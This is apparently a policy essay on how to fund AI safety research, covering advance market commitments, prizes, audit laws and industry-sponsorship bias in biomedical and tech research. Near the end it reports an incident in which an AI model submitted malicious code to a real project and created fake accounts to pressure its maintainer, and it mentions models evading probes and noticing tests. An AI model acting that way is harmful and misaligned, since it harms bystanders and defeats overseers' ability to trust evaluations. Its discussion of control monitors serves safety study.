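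The best-known example concerns vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 Italy, the UK, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. According to Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works*, each manufacturer had to commit to supplying a share of a target of 200 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return it received the same share of the $1.5 billion, paid as an extra $3.50 on each of its early doses.

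In 2010 the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year. That is 15% of the target, so each was entitled to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, this was enough to top up the price of about 64 million doses. At the maximum price, each contract would work out as follows:

| | Doses | Price per dose | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early doses, with the top-up | 64 million | $7.00 | $450 million |
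| Remaining doses | 236 million | $3.50 | $825 million |
| Whole contract | 300 million | $4.25 on average | $1,275 million |

The top-up accounted for less than a fifth of the revenue. Gavi and the recipient countries paid the rest from other budgets, so the fund depended on an existing purchasing system. The donors also tied each company's share to the quantity it promised to supply. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain in *Advance Market Commitments* that with a plain subsidy per dose, a sole supplier could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, though more slowly.

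By 2020 three pneumococcal vaccines had qualified under the commitment and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer and colleagues, who had helped design the commitment, acknowledge that it is uncertain how much of this it caused. Their best evidence is a comparison with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus vaccine.

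Critics thought the companies earned too much. The MSF Access Campaign (2020), run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argued that the designers knew too little about manufacturing costs and might have secured a lower price. Kremer and colleagues reply that more people would have died if the companies had refused to take part. They estimate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was at least a 4% chance that the companies would refuse the lower price. But they note that both companies kept supplying at $2.90, which suggests that at least one would have joined for less.

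The vaccine was also nearly ready. One version was already on sale in rich countries, and versions suited to poorer countries were in late trials, so the commitment mainly gave companies a reason to build factories. The case is weak evidence that a promise to buy can lead researchers to develop something nobody yet knows how to make, which is what a funder would want from much alignment research.

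### Could a fund buy AI safety this way?

The pneumococcal commitment depended on four conditions. The target product profile specified what a vaccine had to do. An independent committee judged whether each vaccine met it. Donors paid by the dose, a unit they could count. The payer was credible because the World Bank took the pledges onto its own balance sheet and the supply contracts were legally binding. The table applies the same conditions to three things an AI safety fund might want to buy.

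| | Alignment method | Interpretability tool | Audit service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Possible for narrow failures | Possible for staged tests | Possible once there is a standard |
| Independent judge | Outside testers with hidden benchmarks | Organisers of a blinded contest | Accredited auditors and a regulator |
| Countable unit | Poor, because one method can serve every model | One model inspected | One audit of one developer |
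| Credible payer | Donors, for a prize | Donors, and perhaps developers | Developers with a legal duty |

Alignment methods are the hardest results to pay for by the unit. Every child needs separate doses of a vaccine, but once researchers publish a training method, any developer can use it for free. A fund could instead pay for each model that a developer trains with the method, but only the developer knows how it trained the model, so whoever judges the claim would need inside access. A one-off prize for the discovery would avoid counting units, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone adopts the method.

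Interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model, are easier to test. Schmidt Sciences has planned a contest in which one set of teams tries to catch models being deceptive without knowing in advance what the deception is. A pull fund could set a pass mark for a contest like that, but it would have to revise the mark often because a tool that passed this year might fail on next year's models. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting held by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists models learning to evade probes as one of the field's measurement problems.

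Audits come closest to vaccines because a developer can order one, an auditor can deliver it by a date, and a regulator can check that it happened. The main weakness is that few firms have a record of testing frontier models, and buyers can't easily tell good firms from bad. Governments are starting to address this. Singapore EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes an accreditation programme for testing firms, announced in May. A non-profit owned by a government agency will run it.

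Vaccine funders also have countries pay part of the price, which, as Kremer and colleagues point out, helps protect donors from buying something that meets the specification but that nobody wants. An AI fund could do the same, for example by paying 80% of the price of a monitoring tool and leaving the AI developer to pay 20%. If no developer would pay that share, either the tool is unsuitable or developers have too little reason to use it, and the fund could find out which before spending more.

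### Proposals for prizes and purchase commitments

Delaney's July 2026 essay *AI safety prizes* proposes an advance market commitment for devices that would restrict a data centre to inference, so it could run existing AI models but not train new ones. Engineers could specify such a device in detail, and a fund could count the units delivered. But data centre owners have no obvious reason to install hardware that limits what their data centres can do, so the plan would also need a law or an agreement between developers.

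Hardware that can be used to prove something to a customer has better prospects. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple find demand from developers, data centres and their customers. Developers want to make credible claims about a model without revealing how it works. Data centres want to show they keep clients' work confidential, and customers want to know they are getting the model they paid for. A fund might need to pay only for the first working versions.

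Delaney doubts that a solution to alignment can be specified in enough detail for a technical prize. He sees more promise in AI control, which aims to keep a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned. Entrants could build a supervisor from a weak model, and the winning supervisor would have to catch a stronger model's malicious actions with a set reliability and within a computing limit. He also warns that prize competitors hide early results and repeat each other's work, and that researchers without savings can't afford to enter.

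He also argues that donors whose investments are growing fast should prefer to pay later. A reader objected that this works only if the donor expects higher returns than the researcher does. If both can double their money in a year, £2 million next year is worth no more to the researcher than £1 million today.

*Pulling on AI safety with money*, a 2026 essay about how to run the OpenAI Foundation, is much more ambitious. It proposes spending a few million dollars to have experts define and price a list of outcomes, then committing billions to buying them. Investors would back promising teams for a share of any winnings. As a warning, the essay cites a contest run by XPRIZE, which organizes large technology competitions. XPRIZE changed the rules midway, and several teams that had met the published criteria failed a subjective round of judging, so XPRIZE awarded no grand prize.

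A commenter on the essay doubted that many alignment problems have measures good enough to grade solutions, and thought AI agents may already be able to work on those that do. The experiments by Chen and colleagues support the second point, and because their agents were cheap to run, a large prize for such a problem could pay far too much. According to the essay, prizes suit problems where the goal is explicit but the route is unknown, such as building a model with properties that a mathematical proof can guarantee. There are far too few problems of this kind to absorb billions of dollars in prize money.

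The prizes on offer so far are smaller. Yang (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, reports that SFC, a non-profit, is offering $5 million to $20 million for safety inspections of frontier developers before they release a model. An independent expert body would lead each inspection and hire a rival developer as a contractor to supply staff, computing and AI systems. Jaan Tallinn is giving at least $5 million and will add one dollar for every two from other donors, up to another $5 million. Inspections are easy to count, but they require the developer's agreement, so a developer with something to hide can refuse.

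*Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes prizes for finished research on corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to accept correction. Harms awarded $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September, and chose the winners alone. Paying for finished work means the funder does not have to specify the work in advance, but it encourages new research only if people expect the prizes to continue, so Harms hopes to make them regular and predictable.

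A bill in the US Congress would have the National Science Foundation run AI prize competitions worth at least $1 million each. *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Cory Booker, 2026) presents the competitions as a way to promote AI innovation generally, so safety research would have to compete with other uses of AI for the money.

### Why developers buy less safety than the public needs

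People can use a public good, such as clean air, without leaving less for others, and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company bears the cost of its safety measures, while much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing.

Suppose that a safety method would cost $10 million to develop and would prevent $1 billion in expected harm. If each of ten developers would gain only $5 million from it, none would pay for it alone. Together they would gain $50 million, so sharing the cost makes sense, but each would do better still if the other nine paid. Suppose instead that the method also makes one developer's product more reliable, raising that company's gain to $15 million. That company will pay the whole cost itself, and everyone else will benefit.

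A joint fund may add little by supporting work that makes models better at following instructions, resisting jailbreaks and completing long tasks without mistakes. Developers already have good reason to do this work because customers pay for those improvements. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety work also advances capabilities, so publishing it widely may spread those capabilities too.

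Other topics offer a single developer much less. Accidents between AI agents from different companies don't fall under any one company's product, which is a good reason for the multi-agent call. Theory may take years to help anyone, and research on failures that only future models will have doesn't improve this year's sales. Independent replication can cost a developer money if an earlier result turns out to be wrong. Developers also have only part of the incentive they need to invest in security. They have a strong commercial reason to stop ordinary thieves, but much of the damage from a stolen model would fall on other people. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that AI companies underinvest in defences against attacks by foreign states.

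Government money could cover these gaps. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment research, a rough figure that is now dated. He proposed a fund to which 11 countries would each give 1% of their public research budgets, and calculated that this would raise the total almost tenfold. He also mentioned tax credits for companies that do alignment research. The fund suits neglected topics better, because a tax credit lets the company choose the research, and much of the subsidy would probably go to work that also improves products.

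Funded safety research may go unused, because only a handful of developers train frontier models and each decides whether to adopt a new method. Adoption may require changes to the training process, more computing power or a less capable product, and a developer can decline without announcing it. A start-up selling safety tools faces the same hold-up problem as a vaccine maker, because its few possible customers can bargain hard. Some could also build their own version after seeing the first one work.

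### How law creates buyers

Legislators can create demand for safety work by requiring it of developers. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they assess and control serious risks. These laws give developers a reason to pay for risk assessments and to employ staff to write and maintain the frameworks. They create less demand for outside checks because neither state requires an independent audit.

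Illinois will require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and its main provisions take effect in January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The law also covers auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold at more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the duty applies to effectively any major developer whose models people in Illinois can use, including companies based elsewhere.

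The law supplies a yearly purchase, a buyer with money and a penalty for not buying, which are much of what a pull fund would have to build. The market will still be small. If ten developers each paid $2 million a year for an audit, annual sales would total $20 million, less than the value of the Alignment Project. Auditors could justify modest spending on better methods from that revenue, but not a long research programme. They also can't be sure the demand will last, because Congress is considering federal rules that could replace state ones.

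The kind of audit a law requires determines which research it creates demand for. Illinois requires auditors to check compliance, so they will need ways to confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, sample internal records without exposing trade secrets, and examine unreleased models securely. An auditor that can do this faster or more reliably will have a selling point. The law gives much less reason to invent a better test for deception, because a developer largely decides in its own framework which tests to run. The conflict-of-interest rules are also important, because a developer that pays for its audit has an interest in an easy one.

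A stricter standard would create broader demand. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes federal minimum standards for every large developer's safety framework, with independent checks on compliance. If the minimum included a reliable test for dangerous capabilities, developers would need that test and researchers would have customers for it. Regulators would first need evidence that the test worked, and no developer has much reason to pay for evidence that could lead to a stricter rule. A joint fund could pay for that evidence, and developers could then buy the resulting audits, much as a partnership develops a vaccine that Gavi later buys.

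Even a strict audit law would do little for research that auditors can't use yet. LawZero's design might one day become part of a standard, but a developer facing an audit in 2028 won't pay for it now. Developers also won't pay for the theory and long-range research that fits poorly into milestone contracts, so governments and philanthropies will have to keep supporting that work with push funding.

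## Research that examines the companies paying for it

Governments and philanthropies could fund this neglected work by themselves, but the AI partnerships also take money from the developers whose models researchers may want to examine. Biomedical partnerships seldom face this problem, because their researchers usually study a disease. A company that gives compounds to a malaria programme gains if the research succeeds. If a candidate drug fails, the company loses money, but nobody blames it for malaria.

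Much AI safety research is about a product that one of the co-funders sells. Researchers may find that the product deceives users or helps criminals. If they publish this, the company may lose customers or face stricter regulation.

Developers have some reason to want flaws found, because they can fix a flaw before it causes damage, but a private report gives them most of that benefit. Publication mainly helps other people, who can avoid the product, check the repair or look for the same flaw in other models. A developer therefore has more reason to hire testers under a confidentiality agreement than to support a joint fund whose grantees publish.

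The conflict is strong in only part of the field.

| Research | What it examines | What success means for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A method for reducing deception | A training process | A better product |
| Theory about incentives for AI systems | No existing product | Little effect for years |
| A test of a model on sale | The developer's product | Possible loss of customers, or new rules |
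| A check on a safety framework | The developer's conduct | Possible penalties, or stricter rules |

Drug companies also pay for studies of their own products, including phase 3 trials whose results can hurt them. But a company needs a successful trial to get permission to sell a drug, and a regulator examines the design and the data. An AI developer can release a model without any study from a joint fund, so research into the harms of products already on sale is a closer comparison. Examples include the Health Effects Institute's work on vehicle exhaust and a trial of moderate drinking that the NIH stopped in 2018.

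### The trial of moderate drinking

For decades, most studies that followed large groups of people found less heart disease among moderate drinkers than among non-drinkers. Oppenheimer and Bayer (2019), in *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?*, describe how critics came to doubt this. The critics argued that many non-drinkers had given up alcohol because they were ill, so comparing them with drinkers makes alcohol look better than it is.

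The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial (MACH) was intended to settle the argument. Researchers planned to enrol 7,800 people aged 50 or over with a raised risk of heart disease and randomly assign them to have either one drink a day, about 15 grams of alcohol, or none. After an average of about six years, they would compare the number of new cases of cardiovascular disease and diabetes in the two groups.

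The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, the part of the NIH responsible for the trial, expected to spend $20 million on it over ten years. Another $67.7 million came from Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard, according to Healio's *NIH ends funding for study of moderate alcohol consumption, CV health* (2018). The five companies were therefore providing about 77% of the money, through the Foundation for the NIH, an intermediary that also manages the Accelerating Medicines Partnership. The foundation's job was to keep the companies away from decisions about the science.

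By then, the researchers and the companies had been in contact for years. *My Primal Scream of Rage*, an essay by the blogger Dynomight in *Asterisk*, reconstructs the story from emails that the NIH later released. The alcohol institute's staff were not allowed to solicit company money, so from 2013 they had outside researchers present the idea to the industry. One was Kenneth Mukamal of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, who had published many papers linking moderate drinking to better health. That July, the institute advertised a planning grant for the kind of trial Mukamal wanted to run. A staff member wrote that a tight timetable would discourage other applicants, and Mukamal's application was the only one. He won the grant for the full trial in 2016.

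The researchers gave the companies good reason to expect favorable results. In 2014 they told executives that the trial was "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe", as Begley and Joseph (2018) reported in *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report*. On a conference call that December, Mukamal said the trial would almost certainly show a benefit for diabetes at least. According to Scientific American's *Controversial Alcohol Study Cancelled by U.S. Health Agency*, the researchers left their earlier meetings with the industry out of the proposal they sent to the foundation in 2015, so the foundation didn't know about those contacts and could not police them.

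The New York Times reported on the meetings in March 2018, and the NIH suspended enrolment in May, when only 105 people had joined. An NIH working group then found that the alcohol institute's staff had steered the grant to Mukamal and hidden key facts from colleagues and the foundation.

The working group also criticised the design. The trial had too few participants and too little follow-up to measure cancer properly. Its main outcome, which combined several kinds of illness, left out heart failure. Any benefit to the heart might appear within a few years, whereas cancers caused by alcohol could take much longer. The working group concluded that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms", and the NIH ended it in June.

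### How the search for money shaped the design

In *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020) studied the emails to see what the companies had tried to influence. They identified 14 topics, among them the sample size, safety monitoring and how the researchers would communicate any bad results. The companies discussed whether the trial would count breast cancer as a secondary outcome, and whether it would exclude women with a family history of the disease. One executive asked whether narrowing the age range would be worthwhile.

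Mitchell and colleagues argue that the search for money produced the bias. Officials at the alcohol institute accepted that the trial was very unlikely to go ahead without the companies. They and the researchers therefore had to convince executives that the design served the companies' commercial interests, and the companies had enough scientific expertise to judge whether it did. Under those conditions, no company needs to order a change, because researchers who want the money can see which outcomes worry the executives and plan the study accordingly. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that officials, researchers and companies produced the biased design together.

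The emails are better evidence of this pressure than of its effects. Mitchell and colleagues list what the companies raised, but they don't match each request with a change in the protocol. The final design did exclude people with a family history of breast cancer, which suited the companies. The investigators said they left out people at the highest risk of harm in order to protect them. Either motive could explain the decision. Once researchers have discussed a design choice with a sponsor that benefits from it, outsiders can't easily tell why the researchers made that choice.

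The companies also gained from the talks in ways unrelated to the trial. Their representatives asked for and received a list of attendees at a research symposium. An executive from a spirits trade association repeatedly brought up a separate government grant for a study of how privatising spirits sales affects drinking. A co-funding partnership can give companies this kind of access to officials even if its grants are sound.

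### The defence of the trial, and the cost of stopping it

Mukamal defended the trial on behalf of its investigators in a statement that Healio printed. He said private sponsors had given no input on the design, and that three outside scientific panels and ten ethics boards had approved it. He also said the trial was large enough to detect the outcomes it was designed to measure, and that the protocol included ways to record heart failure and cancer.

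When they published the trial's design in *The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)*, Spiegelman, Lovato and colleagues (2020) made a narrower claim, that the companies had no contact with them about the trial after committing their money. Dynomight, who quotes the passage, calls this a "late firewall". It began after the companies had discussed the design, and it left them free to withdraw their funding. Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew a $15 million commitment shortly before the NIH ended the trial, as Williams reported in *Anheuser-Busch Won’t Fund Controversial NIH Alcohol Study*. Dynomight counts the power to withdraw as a form of influence.

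Even so, Dynomight thinks the NIH was too quick to cancel the trial. The investigators had registered their analysis in advance, and a data centre at another university would have held the results. The participants were unusually likely to benefit from alcohol, so if even they had gained nothing, doctors could have inferred that drinking was probably harmful for the average person. Dynomight also saw no sign that the NIH had considered replacing the lead investigator or changing the design.

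The argument about the participants holds only if the trial would have found no benefit. A favourable result, which the sponsors expected, would have been much harder to interpret, because doctors would not have known whether the benefit extended to people at lower risk of heart disease or whether later cancers would cancel it out. A revised trial with longer follow-up might have answered those questions, but it would have cost more and needed a new source of money.

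Oppenheimer and Bayer saw no prospect of a replacement trial, though they doubted that even a completed trial would have ended the dispute. A committee reviewed the evidence again in 2024 and reached no conclusions with high certainty, according to the National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts*. High certainty is unlikely without a randomised trial. The failed partnership spent about $15.8 million in public and company money without giving doctors an answer.

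### Company funding and favourable results

Few studies have as many public emails as MACH, but researchers can look for sponsorship bias more widely by comparing published studies with different funders. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

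Lundh and colleagues found that company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to report that the sponsor's product worked. If 40 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 51 of every 100 company-funded studies would. The conclusions of company-funded studies also matched their results less often, although this finding is based on only six papers.

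Standard checks for weak methods did not explain the difference. Those checks cover problems such as patients knowing which treatment they received, but are less likely to catch a sponsor that compares its drug with a poor alternative or asks only questions likely to produce favorable results. Companies may also pay for large trials only when they already have good reason to think a product works, which would be an innocent explanation for part of the difference.

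Co-funding seems to reduce, but not eliminate, the tendency of company-funded trials to favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) examined 409 highly cited trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and in about 80% of those they funded with others. The lower figure doesn't prove that co-funding made the research fairer, because public agencies and charities may prefer to fund trials whose outcomes are less certain. Both figures are probably high partly because scientists tend to cite successful trials.

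A developer that pays for a test of its own model has the same interest in a favorable result as a drug company. These percentages can't show how large the effect would be in AI safety, where studies differ so much that funded and independent ones are hard to compare.

### Whether other partners restore trust

Research partners might hope that including a university or a government agency will reassure people who distrust a company in the partnership. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, tested this in three experiments. They described a proposed health study to American adults recruited online, and varied only the partners. The 15 versions covered every combination of one to four partners from the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit.

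In the first experiment, 526 people read about a study of small amounts of trans fats in food, and in the second, 627 read about a study of genetically modified grain. Participants in both rated how fair they expected the partnership to be from 1 to 7, for example whether it would hide unwelcome findings. The table gives the average ratings for five of the 15 versions.

| Partners | Trans fats | Modified grain |
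|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| All four partners | 4.56 | 4.80 |
| University alone | 5.17 | 5.05 |
| University, agency and non-profit | 5.29 | 5.03 |
| University and non-profit | 5.48 | 5.32 |

Including Kellogg's in a partnership lowered its fairness rating by an average of 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Including the non-profit raised it by 0.41 and 0.27. The university and the government agency had no statistically significant effect. People who thought a partnership less fair were also less willing to act on its results and less likely to want the government to pay attention to them.

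In the trans-fat experiment, adding the other three partners to Kellogg's closed a little over half of the gap between Kellogg's alone and those three partners without Kellogg's. In the grain experiment, it closed nearly four-fifths. These shares are rough because each version had 26 to 50 readers.

In the third experiment, 222 people explained their views of the trans-fat study. When Kellogg's took part, 69% described its involvement as a problem, and 30% thought the other partners might keep the company in check. Some compared Kellogg's to the tobacco industry.

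Besley and colleagues measured what people believed about imaginary studies, so their results don't show whether mixed partnerships are in fact less biased. They also told participants nothing about firewalls or independent advisory boards, which might have made the partnerships look fairer. Still, neither government nor university partners reliably made a partnership look fairer, which is awkward for the Alignment Project because it relies on a government institute and university researchers for much of its credibility. People in the third experiment did generally have more confidence in the university than in the other partners to counterbalance Kellogg's.

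### Selective funding

Selective funding means that a company supports honest researchers whose questions or methods tend to produce results it likes, and doesn't fund others. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, the kind that later proved deadly in CAST. Drug companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to find the drugs safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent in the field because of that support.

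Developers' funding can lower the share of studies that report deception even if no team changes its methods or hides a result. Suppose 100 teams each run one study of whether AI models deceive people. Half use brief tests, which find deception 10% of the time, and half use longer tests, which find it 60% of the time. Together they report deception in 35 of the 100 studies. Developers then fund the teams that use brief tests, and those teams triple their output. The field now produces 200 studies, 45 of which report deception, so the share falls from 35% to 22.5%.

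Companies can also fund sound research that draws attention away from their products. Coca-Cola paid for work on the link between obesity and inactivity, a real problem that soft drinks don't cause. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a similar pattern when technology companies support research into why users share false news, because that research puts less emphasis on how the companies designed their platforms.

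Design choices also give a sponsor room to influence results. Meta's researchers counted some of Facebook's benefits as statistically significant under ordinary or lenient rules. When Meta and academic researchers studied possible harms around the 2020 US election, they used a stricter rule that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. They found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. That is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the correction raised it to 0.076, and the researchers treated the effect as not significant. The stricter rule is good practice, but Meta's researchers had not applied it to the benefits.

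### Company ties in AI and social media research

Social media research is a warning for AI safety because companies there also control much of what scientists need. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken money from these companies or written papers with their staff. They counted only ties within the three to five years for which the journals require disclosure.

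Nearly half of the papers (49%) had such a tie, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the text. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support. Editors and reviewers also had ties, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that at most one paper in five had no company tie among its authors, editors or reviewers.

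Company ties were more common than average in research on how people share misinformation and less common in research on how platforms work. Selective funding could produce that pattern, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether companies changed researchers' interests or chose people who already had them. A tie can be as slight as one paper written with a company employee, and counting ties doesn't show that any finding was wrong.

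AI research also has close ties to companies. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, analysed 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. About 28% had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 the share was over a third. Fewer than 3% had only company authors, so most papers with a company author also had authors from universities or other non-commercial bodies. The association that runs the field's main conferences did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. Bosten and Kleinberg count any company affiliation as a conflict and take no position on whether these conflicts distorted the results.

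Hidden ties can also affect policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines an article that urged policymakers to require strong evidence before adopting far-reaching AI rules. Five of the article's 17 authors, including Meta's vice-president of AI research, had company positions that it didn't mention. The publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies. Casper and colleagues oppose the article's position, which gives them a motive to criticise it, but readers can check the affiliations themselves.

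These ties leave a co-funding partnership with fewer independent reviewers as well as fewer independent researchers. An intermediary that excluded everyone with a recent company connection would lose many of the people who know the technology best.

### What the assurances in AI partnerships cover

OpenAI says that its grant leaves the Alignment Project's selection process unchanged. The company joined after applications had closed, so researchers had no reason to design their projects to please it. In the MACH trial, by contrast, researchers sought the companies' support before the firewall was in place. The timing is less reassuring about Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which were founding backers. OpenAI's statement also doesn't address renewal, which matters because an intermediary that hopes for another gift may avoid awkward topics without being asked.

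The AI Safety Fund has a different weakness, because an industry body now manages it. *Are industry-funded charities promoting “advocacy-led studies” or “evidence-based science”?* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) examines a charity in a similar position, the International Life Sciences Institute. The charity, which a senior Coca-Cola executive founded and food companies helped to fund, said that it did not lobby.

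Steele and colleagues read 17,163 pages of documents that a campaign group had obtained through freedom of information requests. They found signs that the charity had promoted its funders' interests to governments and the World Health Organization. The charity also suspended its Mexican branch after the branch sponsored a conference that included discussion of soft drink taxes. One of the researchers belonged to the campaign group, but the team published the emails so that readers could judge the interpretation.

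The Frontier Model Forum is more open than the charity was, because it presents itself as an industry body. Its fund also pays for work that could embarrass its members, such as Apollo Research's monitors for detecting AI agents with hidden aims. But sending money through a separate organisation does little to protect researchers if the companies control that organisation.

The multi-agent call shows how hard it is for outsiders to recognise selective funding. Its topic is a good use of shared money, but it also threatens developers less than a direct test of one company's model would, because it spreads responsibility among several companies. Nothing suggests that Google DeepMind backed the topic for that reason. To detect a bias, an outsider would need to know which proposals the funders rejected.

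### An adverse report on a co-funder's model

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published serious criticism of a model from one of the Alignment Project's backers. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes a cybersecurity test the Institute ran in July on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. It had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The Institute says no harm resulted.

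The Institute then replayed the scenario. The model attacked just as often when testers told it the target was a real person with no connection to the test, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic's own published account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, calls the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

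The Institute published a damaging report about Anthropic's model even though Anthropic had contributed to the Alignment Project. This is better evidence of independence than a promise in a grant announcement, because the Institute had something to lose by publishing.

This example is weaker evidence about the researchers who receive grants. The British government funds the Institute, which could continue its work without Anthropic's contribution to one programme. A university team that needs a renewed grant to pay its staff has much more to lose.

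The incident would also have been difficult to keep quiet, since someone outside the Institute was affected and could have spoken about it. A better test would be a flaw that only the Institute's staff and the developer knew about. Outsiders cannot tell from one report how often the Institute publishes bad news, because they would see the same report whether it had found one serious flaw or five. The Institute also depends on developers for access to some models, which may give them more influence than their donations do.

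### The case for taking company money

A public agency might accept these risks because refusing company money on principle can mean that nobody does the research. The MACH trial, for example, would have cost about $100 million, and the alcohol institute's entire budget was roughly $500 million a year. The institute's scientists considered the trial a priority but did not think they could pay for it alone.

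AI safety funders face this choice less often. The projects that OpenAI's gift added to the Alignment Project might otherwise have received nothing, but the British government later promised the AI Security Institute £120 million, more than twenty times as much. The amount companies can give is a stronger reason to accept their money for expensive experiments on large models than for ordinary research grants.

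Companies also contribute expertise. A developer's staff may have seen a failure months before outside researchers, and can warn them that a planned test won't work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues are highly critical of technology companies' influence, but in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* they still oppose a complete separation, saying that working with companies gives academics data they could not get otherwise and helps their ideas reach real products.

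That last benefit is especially important for AI safety, where developers may otherwise ignore the results. A company that has paid for a project and followed its progress may be more willing to adopt the results. Its engineers can also warn early if a method would be too slow or expensive to use. This advantage is greatest for research that improves the product, such as work on reducing deception.

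Company funding is least useful when researchers test a model that is already on sale. They may still need the developer's technical help, but this is when the developer has the most at stake in the findings, and the studies can be inexpensive. If each cost £450,000, the Alignment Project's average grant, ten would cost £4.5 million, less than 4% of the extra money the British government has promised the Institute.

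## Computing, model access and donated AI wealth

Governments could pay for tests of models already on sale without taking money from the developers. Researchers would still need access to the models, and often more computing than a university owns. Developers and cloud companies can donate these in kind. If philanthropies shared the cost, some of their money might come from people who hold shares in the companies under study. A rule that bars only cash grants from developers would still allow both kinds of support.

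### How drug companies contribute without paying cash

A drug company can give academics a compound that failed against one disease so they can try it against another. It can also share records from old trials or lend its chemists to a project for a few days a week. Researchers may value this help more than money because nobody else can supply it, but partners find it hard to agree on what it is worth.

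The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), a European research partnership, had to put a monetary value on companies' in-kind contributions. According to EFPIA's *In-kind contributions to IMI projects*, the European Commission set up the partnership in 2007 with EFPIA, the drug industry's European trade body. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 73/2008* (2008) required the companies to contribute staff, equipment, consumables and other resources worth at least as much as the European cash. In the partnership's second phase, the companies received no public money and counted their costs of carrying out the projects as contributions, according to the Innovative Medicines Initiative's *Terms of Reference for the Certification*.

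If a company lends a project half the time of a scientist who costs it €160,000 a year, it reports a contribution of €80,000, which can match €80,000 of public money. An auditor can check her salary and timesheets, but will struggle to find out whether she would have done the same work anyway. If she would have, the company has met the rule without adding anything. In 40 grants from the second phase, €381 million of in-kind contributions matched €391 million of European money, so industry's claim to be paying half depended on valuations like this one.

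Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained in *More private than public* (2020) of "a litany of problems with industry in-kind funding". In a statement answering criticism of the partnership, the trade body EFPIA said that auditors certified each company's method of reporting and that the partnership's office checked it. It also argued that the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, had no role in auditing companies that received no EU funds. EFPIA published the industry's total but not what each company gave.

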